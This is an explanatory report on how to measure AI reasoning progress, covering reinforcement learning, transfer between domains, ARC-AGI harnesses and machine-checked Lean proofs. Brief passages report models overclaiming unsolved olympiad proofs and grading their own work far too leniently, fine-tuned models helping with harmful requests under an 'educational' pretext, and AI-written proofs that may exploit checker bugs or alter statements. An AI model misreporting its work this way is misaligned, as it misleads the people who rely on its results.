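The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school problems. When the models first learned from worked solutions, as they usually do, reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent.

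Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reasoning training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them dependable. If it has the component skills but can't combine them, training may teach it to, but only if some complete solutions appear during training and can be rewarded. If it lacks the component skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments, some models that had mastered every component still learned nothing until they saw a few combined examples.

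The evidence seems to show roughly that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, at least on problems slightly beyond its earlier training, but mostly doesn't on familiar ones. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) still calls the question "actively debated". Nobody outside the leading companies can say which of these describes their latest models. The open studies mostly use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the controlled studies often use far smaller ones.

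### What the first reasoning models were worth

Another way to measure the change is to estimate how much more pretraining would have produced the same scores. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's o1, assuming that o1 was GPT-4o with reasoning training added. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computation used to pretrain them, then found the amount of computation at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, this was about 9 times the amount used to pretrain GPT-4o.

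Epoch AI's central estimate is a factor of 10, with a range of 1 to 100, based on three science and mathematics benchmarks and a similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training, so even a factor of 3 would have been well worth the expense.

The wide range is justified because few models were available to fit the curve, contamination may have raised some scores, and the pairings are partly guesswork. The curve also ignores other improvements in pretraining, so the estimate is probably too low. Because the method uses ordinary scores, it can't distinguish an ability to solve new problems from more dependable success on problems the model could already solve.

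Part of the gain came from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that number by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI found that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain was tenfold, each accounted for a factor of about 3.2.

### Comparing models at equal cost

Pass@k has the same problem with longer answers, because it compares the models at an equal number of attempts, regardless of how many tokens each attempt uses. Suppose a base model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes 1,000 tokens per attempt, while the trained model solves it 30% of the time and writes 10,000. The base model can make ten attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for one, which gives it a 40% chance of at least one success.

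Whether that counts as a win for the base model depends on whether the correct answer can be picked out of the ten. If a program can test them, the user gets the correct one. If not, somebody has to choose, and picking the most common answer won't help much when only one in twenty is right. A fair comparison at equal cost therefore has to include a way of choosing, such as a vote, and count what it costs.

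Extra computing at answer time can't explain the trained model's lead in Abdulsalam and colleagues' result, because both models had the same length limit and the base model had 64 times as many attempts.

Comparing models at a single computing budget can still mislead, since one model may be better with little computing and another with a lot. It is safer to run each model at several budgets and compare the whole curves, as in this invented example.

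| Cost per problem | $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| New model | 40% | 55% | 70% |

A developer could compare the new model at $10 with the old one at 10 cents and announce a gain of 40 points. At equal cost the gain is 10 points, and the other 30 come from spending a hundred times as much. The curves also show savings, since the new model would reach 45% for between 10 cents and a dollar. If the new curve matched the old one but extended further to the right, the only gain would be the ability to use a larger budget, which may still be worth having.

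Prices are convenient for buyers but can change suddenly even when the model stays the same. For measuring technical progress, an estimate of the computation is better, and a token count is a rough substitute when the models are of similar size.

### Why dependability can be enough

If reasoning training only makes a model reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, its gains have a ceiling. Yue and colleagues tested six training algorithms. A model trained with the standard one solved 25% of new problems on one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. That leaves 44 points to gain before further progress would require a better base model. On a trend line, this would look like a level shift. If training also extends the range of problems a model can solve, problems that were too hard become suitable training material for the next round, and a lasting change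 in slope is more plausible. Similarly, a single impressive result is less of an advance in range if an older model can reproduce it given enough attempts.

But greater dependability on small problems can become a new ability on large ones. A task might consist of ten problems, each of which needs the previous answer. A base model that solves each problem 10% of the time would almost certainly solve any one of them within 256 attempts, so a large-k test on single problems would show no gain from training. Its chance of solving all ten in one attempt is one in ten billion, whereas a trained model that solves each problem 95% of the time would solve all ten about 60% of the time.

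If a program could check each answer before the next problem began, the base model could retry after each wrong answer and would finish in about 100 attempts. So dependability matters most on long tasks where nothing checks the intermediate steps, and much ordinary work is like this.

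## Transfer to untrained domains and unfamiliar tasks

Training a model in one subject sometimes makes it better at another that the training didn't target, which researchers call transfer. Transfer suggests a general advance, because contamination and practice with a test's format should mostly raise scores on the affected tests. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at planning deliveries, the model has probably learned more than how to pass mathematics tests.

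Establishing transfer requires knowing what the training targeted, which companies seldom publish. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner gives the example of Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching questions on the web. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks automatically at large scale, which would explain the tool's abilities without any transfer, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had made the underlying model so quick to learn that a little browsing practice was enough.

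The distance between the trained and tested tasks also matters. Near transfer is improvement on a close relative of the trained task, such as a new type of mathematics problem, while far transfer is improvement on a different kind of work, such as planning or law. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested near transfer by training a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then giving it ordinary problems. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%, but some of that gain may come from giving answers in a form the grader could read. On GSM8k, where the original model already gave readable answers, the score rose only from 83% to 88%.

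### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Researchers can get around the secrecy by training a model themselves. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger Qwen model, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

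| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
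| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning worked about equally well on mathematics. Outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered many of them. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 published models, although those models also differed in size and training data.

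To compare models, they calculate a Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the gain by the base model's score. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, then divide the average for the untrained group by the average for mathematics:

index = (average relative gain elsewhere ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

Dividing by the base score gives much more weight to tests with a low starting point. On the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the index calculated from the published scores is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for supervised fine-tuning. (The paper reports 79.6 and 68.6, which don't follow from its own table.) Without the planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7%, the two figures fall to about 15 and about zero. A second version of the supervised model, trained on shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5. It did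 no better outside mathematics than the first version, but its gain in mathematics was so small that the ratio became very large.

Some of the losses may not reflect lost ability either. In Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the same base model scored 72.8% on HaluEval after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with 2.3% in Huan and colleagues' earlier study. The model's MATH-500 scores before fine-tuning also differed, at 77.8% in the newer study and 60.4% in the earlier one. Differences this large probably have a lot to do with prompts and grading.

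Ren and colleagues first repeated the earlier experiment with a single pass through about 20,000 solutions, and again saw weak transfer. But when they trained for eight passes, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and science scores from 44.1% to 63.3%. Had they stopped training at the lowest point, they would have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't transfer.

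The gains depended on the training data and the model. Training on poor solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking transferred along with, or instead of, mathematical knowledge. Weaker models gained little and often just wrote longer answers. The training also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, and some justified helping by calling the purpose educational.

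In most comparisons, supervised fine-tuning also had fewer examples to learn from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning generated eight answers to each problem, while the supervised model was trained on only one. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning fell short of that result with one answer per problem, matched it with about 138,000 answers, the same total as reinforcement learning had used, and exceeded it when the answers came from a suitable mixture of sources. Most of the answers in that mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this approach still depends on it.

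Even the ten-point gain calls for caution, because three of the twelve tests account for about eight of those points if all tests count equally. One of the three is MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the model after reinforcement learning 45.7%, and one supervised model 1.1%. A model that scores far below guessing is failing to give answers that the grader accepts, so some of the apparent transfer of reasoning may be better answer formatting.

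Transfer also depends on which domain a model is trained on and which it is tested on. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in one of four domains at a time and found that its mathematics improved regardless of the training domain. Science improved somewhat less readily, and logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit to other domains varies sharply with the training domain. Random rewards can also raise Qwen models' mathematics scores, so gains in mathematics are weak evidence of transfer in those models. A more interesting result comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026), which trained an OLMo model further on logic puzzles only and found that what it calls the model's hard-maths ceiling rose from 16% to 36%.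 The model had surely seen mathematics earlier in its training, so the puzzles may have made existing knowledge easier to use.

### Why correlated scores don't settle it

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading models, but they can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was slightly lower between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, than between those from the same category (0.68 versus 0.79).

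A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component gave positive weight to every benchmark listed and captured about half the variation. It seems to reflect general capability. The second component, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at agent tasks with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's.

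The general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Suppose a company has separate teams for mathematics, law and translation, and each team adds 10 points a year in its own subject without helping the others. The company's models might score 30% on all three tests one year, 40% the next and 50% the year after. The scores would be perfectly correlated even though no improvement transferred between subjects.

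Comparing models released years apart makes different benchmarks seem to measure the same ability, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but acknowledges that the order of release inflates such figures. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. That could mean that models had become more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Scores on some of those benchmarks were also near the maximum, where the remaining differences are mostly noise. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier analyses disagreed on the number of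 components, with one finding three and another finding one.

Epoch AI regards the Anthropic component as slight evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's hardest tier. This result fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have started investing in mathematics or a more general ability may have caught up. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component, though nobody outside a company knows which tasks are unusual for its models.

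### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tries to avoid this problem by inventing tasks that require very little knowledge. People can solve its puzzles without training, so a model that can't solve them is presumably bad at learning something new.

| Version | What it asks | Released | How fast it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 2019 | OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in December 2024 |
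| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with puzzles that resist trying every possible rule | March 2025 | Effectively saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness |

The three versions lasted about five years, one year and half a year. These durations don't cleanly measure acceleration, because the first version came out before language models were good at such puzzles, while many companies worked on the later ones from the start. The methods also differed. According to Toner, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, and OpenAI used an undisclosed method to choose among them. The Decoder attributes the saturation of the first two versions largely to the software that people built around the models.

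*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles, and players get no rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They have to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

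The score measures efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) describes a penalty that grows with the square of the excess over the human number of actions, and more weight for later levels. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1%. A model that learned to use fewer actions could jump from almost nothing to a high score without completing any more levels. This probably explains only part of the rise, because ARC Prize observed that once leading models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

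The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that every game is solvable by people, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The human result does not mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### Two harnesses, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and OpenAI looked into why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it became too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning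 and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model on both kinds of harness.

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
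| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, points out that the like-for-like comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. About 55 of the 92 points therefore came from changing the model and 37 from changing the harness. Changing the harness first would alter the split somewhat, but the public games suggest that the model would still account for most of the gain.

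Astra scored higher on the harness that kept its earlier reasoning, even though its best run there cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 on the standard harness. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed. On the other harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even at the lowest setting. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than doing a lot of new reasoning each turn.

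The second harness gave Astra no hints about the games, so it still had to discover the rules. The standard harness also tests whether the model can write notes good enough to work from later. The 99.9% score is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do as OpenAI sells it, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models or with the trend.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the settings its customers get, and it presented Astra as having saturated the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize will now publish both scores. It calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the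 standard harness.

We can't tell from the score whether the jump reflects transfer to unfamiliar tasks. The semi-private games were hidden, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. But ARC Prize had published 25 similar games, and a company could train on those or generate thousands more like them. Success on the hidden games would then be near transfer. If OpenAI did no such training, the result would be much more impressive. Unusual tasks don't always produce a jump, since progress on WeirdML, which also uses them, followed a straight line.

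### From checkable answers to judgement

Unlike much useful work, ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite ways to win. Reinforcement learning has concentrated on mathematics and code because programs can easily grade the answers. Toner notes that being easy to grade isn't the same as having a definite answer. There is a definite answer to whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance, but finding it may take a laboratory. A request for a poem that meets certain constraints has no single right answer, yet a program can check many of the constraints.

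People who expect gains to spread point to general habits that models learn from mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake or breaking a problem into parts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 automatically graded mathematics problems. In open-ended conversation, an AI judge then preferred its answers to a reference model's 29.9% of the time, up from 4.3%. Its programming also improved, but its GPQA Diamond score didn't change.

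Sceptics can point to the same study. When Yin and colleagues instead trained the base model on 5,000 conversation prompts, with a reward model that predicts human preferences, the share reached 61.2%. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3%. So more training on checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap. On a second conversation test, the lead remained after a correction for length and formatting, which makes it less likely that the reward model only taught a style the judge liked.

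Surprisingly, the model trained on conversation also did about as well on MATH-500 (79.2%) as the one trained on mathematics (79.8%). Perhaps a reward model that has learned human preferences also rewards sound reasoning. Or this may be another case of Qwen improving at mathematics with almost any training.

METR found that the leading models were weaker on work that called for judgement, which suggests that spillover has been limited. Companies' spending on training data for particular industries also suggests this, although Epoch AI notes that they might buy such data even if transfer were excellent. Toner guessed in 2025 that automatic grading would reach a few more domains and that small, hand-picked sets of examples would then be enough for many others. That still looks plausible, and it would allow broad improvement without much far transfer in the strict sense.

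### A transfer ratio

A useful indicator would compare the gain in domains the training left alone with the gain in the one it targeted:

transfer ratio = average untargeted gain ÷ targeted gain

Before training starts, the developer has to name the target and held-out domains, keep held-out material out of the new training, and let an outside auditor check. The old and new models then take the same tests with the same harness and computing budget. A control is also necessary because much of the apparent transfer in the experiments may come from answer formats. The control could be a copy of the old model given an equal amount of training with random rewards, or one trained only to format its answers.

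In this invented example, the new training targets competition mathematics.

| | Old model | Control | New model | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (targeted) | 40% | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| A new type of mathematics problem (near) | 35% | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
| Planning (far) | 30% | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| Law (far) | 50% | 51% | 51% | 0 points |

The near-transfer ratio is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. The average far gain is 2 points, so the far-transfer ratio is 0.1. Without the control, the average far gain would be 6.5 points and the targeted gain 25, for a ratio of 0.26. Most of that far gain would come from the improved format on the planning test. Using log-odds instead of percentage points gives nearly the same ratios here, because all the scores are well away from the floor and ceiling.

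With 1,000 questions per domain and independent errors, the average far gain has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true gain in this example could easily be zero. The ratio also doesn't measure how large the gains are, since a model that gained one point everywhere would have a ratio of 1. Evaluators should therefore publish the gains themselves. They also shouldn't calculate a ratio when the targeted gain is within its margin of error, a rule that would prevent most figures like 741.5.

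A general advance would produce clear gains in several far domains and a higher ratio than the previous generation's training achieved on the same tests. Once a developer trains on a held-out domain, gains there are no longer evidence of transfer, so the list of held-out domains needs replacing from time to time. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio from published scores because they don't know which domains belong in the numerator.

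## Machine-checked proofs on problems with known answers

Outsiders seldom know how a company trained a model, but if the model writes its proofs in a formal language, they can use a program to check every step. The score then doesn't depend on a human or AI grader, though it still depends on whether the test posed the right problem and how much computing the model used.

### What Lean certifies

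A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The one most AI systems use is called Lean. A complete statement and proof in Lean can fit on one line:

```lean
example : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement that 2 + 2 does not equal 5. The part after `:=` is the proof, where the command `decide` tells Lean to prove the statement by calculation. Harder theorems need longer proofs, usually built from smaller results called lemmas. Lean turns each proof into elementary logical steps, which its core program, the kernel, checks.

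If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the proof uses. Axioms are statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Lean has three standard ones, but an author can add others. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a later theorem that relies on the gap will still look proved. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends listing every axiom behind a theorem, which also exposes any use of `sorry`.

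The manual advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, since they might exploit a bug or change what a statement means. Lean's *Comparator* checks such proofs against a trusted copy of the statement, kept by whoever sets the problem. It builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that it proves the same statement using only permitted axioms, and runs it through the kernel. It can also use a second, independently written checker.

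Even then, acceptance doesn't show that the formal statement matches the intended problem, that the result is new, or that the model worked unaided. A finished proof may contain no trace of failed attempts or hints. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, for example, describes plans to have coding agents translate an AI-written proof from ordinary language into Lean.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

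Small details of a formal language can change a problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a translation that overlooks this can turn a hard theorem into an easy or false one.

This happened with problem 480 in the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof, but the mathematician John Baez reports that the proof was trivial and relied on an error in the formal statement, so it did not solve the intended problem.

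Aristotle's proof for problem 124 had a different flaw. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, confirmed in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started, that the Lean statement matched a question Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions, and this was the easy one. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key condition, without which the claim followed from a known result. So even a faithful translation into Lean may not be the problem people care about.

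A problem that asks for an answer as well as a proof creates another loophole. Suppose a system must say whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, is true or false, and prove its answer. Comparator's documentation shows that the system could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer, then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so someone has to inspect the answer.

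Errors in formal benchmarks are common. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced a set of school and olympiad problems that people had translated by hand into several formal languages. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 problems with their Lean versions and found discrepancies in more than half. Some Lean versions were easier than the originals because they added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers. Another 16 were impossible to prove as written.

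Ospanov and colleagues then tested pairs of models, with one translating each problem into Lean and the other proving the translation. With the strongest pair on the test half of the benchmark, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of problems, but only 49.2% of problems also had a translation close enough to the original to earn credit. After the researchers corrected the benchmark, the same pair scored 74.2% and 69.7%, so the stricter score rose by about 20 percentage points with no change to the models.

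AI judges missed many bad translations. For one translation model, an automated judge approved the translations of 97.5% of the test problems, while people approved 62.7%. Checking the proof by machine is therefore of limited use if another language model decides whether the translated statement is right.

### Why a proof is harder to fake than an answer

A proof, unlike a final answer, has to justify every step. In 2025 this requirement made a very large difference to how well reasoning models performed. The models were already doing about as well as top human contestants on tests with numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven of them the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

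Each model attempted every problem four times. Four people with olympiad experience marked the solutions out of 7, with two marking each problem independently. Seven models averaged 2 points or fewer out of 42. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, or 30%, but it came out after the problems were public. The best model available before then, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%.

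The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. Some put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to training that rewards final answers.

AI graders scored solutions far too high, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9.

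Later models scored far higher, up to 97.6% for Mythos Preview on the 2026 contest. AI models graded those solutions too, but lenient marking probably can't explain the score, because the highest average from any AI grader in the 2025 experiment was only 57%. Still, a stronger model may also write more convincing mistakes, so it is worth checking a sample by hand or in Lean.

Human graders can give partial credit and read ordinary mathematical writing, whereas Lean rejects a whole proof for one small gap. Petrov and colleagues consider this too harsh on mostly correct reasoning. The objection is weaker when a system can run Lean as it works, because it can use the error messages to fix small mistakes before submitting.

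A more lasting limitation is that Lean can check only what people have defined in it. In November 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the discussion of problem 124 that Lean's main library defined neither of the two quantities in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another famous problem. Libraries grow, but formal tests still favour areas of mathematics that are easy to state.

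### From under 1% to a perfect score on PutnamBench

PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam Competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates in North America. *PutnamBench* (2024) reported that no method tested solved more than 1% of the problems, and predicted that progress would require "significant breakthroughs" in planning proofs, inventing lemmas and using existing libraries. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems were reported to have solved all 672 problems in the Lean version by 30 September 2026. Four of these results are listed "with answers", which apparently means that the problem statement included the answer and the system only had to prove it.

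The systems had very different budgets, as a selection from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) shows.

| System | Problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | One attempt with 10 tool calls |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days of computing on an H20 chip |
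| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | 500 | $23 on average |
| Aleph Prover, $400 limit | 637 | $54 on average |
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | $68 on average |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved nearly twice as many problems as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with less than a fifth of the attempts. That looks like a real improvement, provided the attempts cost about the same. The budget can matter a lot. Aleph solved 168 more problems, a quarter of the benchmark, with a limit of $1,400 instead of $100, although some of the gain may come from newer versions of the software. The harness matters too, since G-Research's best recipe for general coding agents found 213 proofs.

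Extra attempts are especially useful here because Lean can identify a valid proof among thousands of failures. The leaderboard therefore measures something close to pass@k, where k can be very large. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the company's account of its perfect score in August, reports an average of 2,538 calls to Lean per problem and a maximum of 37,061. The average proof took about six hours and cost $74. Aleph tried each problem with a $100 limit, then raised the limit in stages for those it hadn't solved. The most expensive problem cost $1,469.

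The company also had to change the test, because Aleph found 28 problems whose Lean version didn't match the English one. Staff checked Aleph's corrections, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all of them. The changes seem legitimate, but the reported costs leave out any attempts on those problems before the correction, and earlier systems were tested on different versions of some problems.

The leaderboard can't show whether the rise was one breakthrough or many smaller steps. The rise is far too large for 28 faulty statements to explain, and Aleph's proofs contain 18 theorems or lemmas on average, so systems now do much of what PutnamBench's creators thought was missing. But the models, harnesses and budgets all changed along the way, and even steady progress looks sudden when a score goes from the bottom of the scale to the top, as this one did. Running the 2025 and 2026 systems on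 the corrected problems with the same limits would help. New problems would be better still, since human solutions to the old ones are public.

Researchers have moved on to harder theorems. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization mostly uses results that already have a proof in ordinary language, so a system may need to translate and complete an argument more than discover one. Axiom Prover leads it with 264 problems solved, including John Milnor's theorem that a seven-dimensional sphere can have more than one smooth structure. Participants choose which solutions to submit, so the count doesn't show how often systems fail. The organisers also usually dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve with a single query, which they acknowledge puts Aristotle at a disadvantage.

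### Three years at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six new problems each year, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. AI systems went from a silver-medal score in 2024 to reported perfect scores in 2026, but the conditions changed over that period.

| Year and systems | Method | Time | Human help | Grading | Result |
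|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Formal proofs, with AlphaProof using Lean | Two to three days | People translated the problems into formal language | Computer checks, then two mathematicians applied the IMO's marking rules | 28 points |
| 2025: Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Proofs in ordinary language | The contestants' time limit | None reported | IMO graders for Google; former medallists recruited by OpenAI for its own | 35 points each |
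| 2026: Huawei and Xiaohongshu | Xiaohongshu used a language model | A set time limit | None, by Xiaohongshu's account | Reportedly the IMO organisers | 42 points each |
| 2026: four models tested by an investor | Not described | Not described | Not described | AI agents based on Claude | 42 points each |

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check each attempt. During the contest, it kept training on variations of the problems, which is partly why it needed days. A specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem.

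The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their solutions in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate them. The IMO's organisers confirmed Google's score, but not OpenAI's. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports both scores as 35 points.

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the 2026 problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also describes both Chinese results as officially graded. These reports seem to rely mainly on the companies' announcements, so they are weaker evidence than the organisers' confirmation of Google's 2025 score. The investor's results, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic,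 Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, were not officially graded.

Scores of 28, 35 and 42 are a steady gain of one problem a year, but they probably understate the change between 2024 and 2025, when the time fell from days to hours and people no longer had to translate the problems. Six problems also make a very coarse scale, and one that happens to suit the models can add 7 points. Seven students got full marks in 2026, compared with five the year before, so the contest wasn't obviously much easier for the top students. But 42 is the maximum, so the IMO can no longer show whether progress is speeding up.

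The comparison with the US olympiad suggests a much sharper jump. The best public models scored 25% to 30% on its 2025 problems, and a few months later two unreleased models scored 83% at the IMO. But DeepSeek-R1's 24 solutions to the US problems cost 91 cents in total, about 4 cents each. The IMO models could reason for hours, and a time limit doesn't cap computing, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Part of the jump may have come from spending more. Testing the public and unreleased models on both contests with equal budgets, at several budget sizes, would show how much.

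### A specification for a proof indicator

In a fair test, the organisers would write the statements in Lean before any model sees them, have at least two mathematicians compare them with the originals, and fix the library version so that the definitions don't change. Epoch AI does much of this for its benchmark of open Erdős problems, where Bloom reviewed each machine-translated statement. If a model later exposes an error in a statement, the organisers should correct it and rerun the old model as well as the new one.

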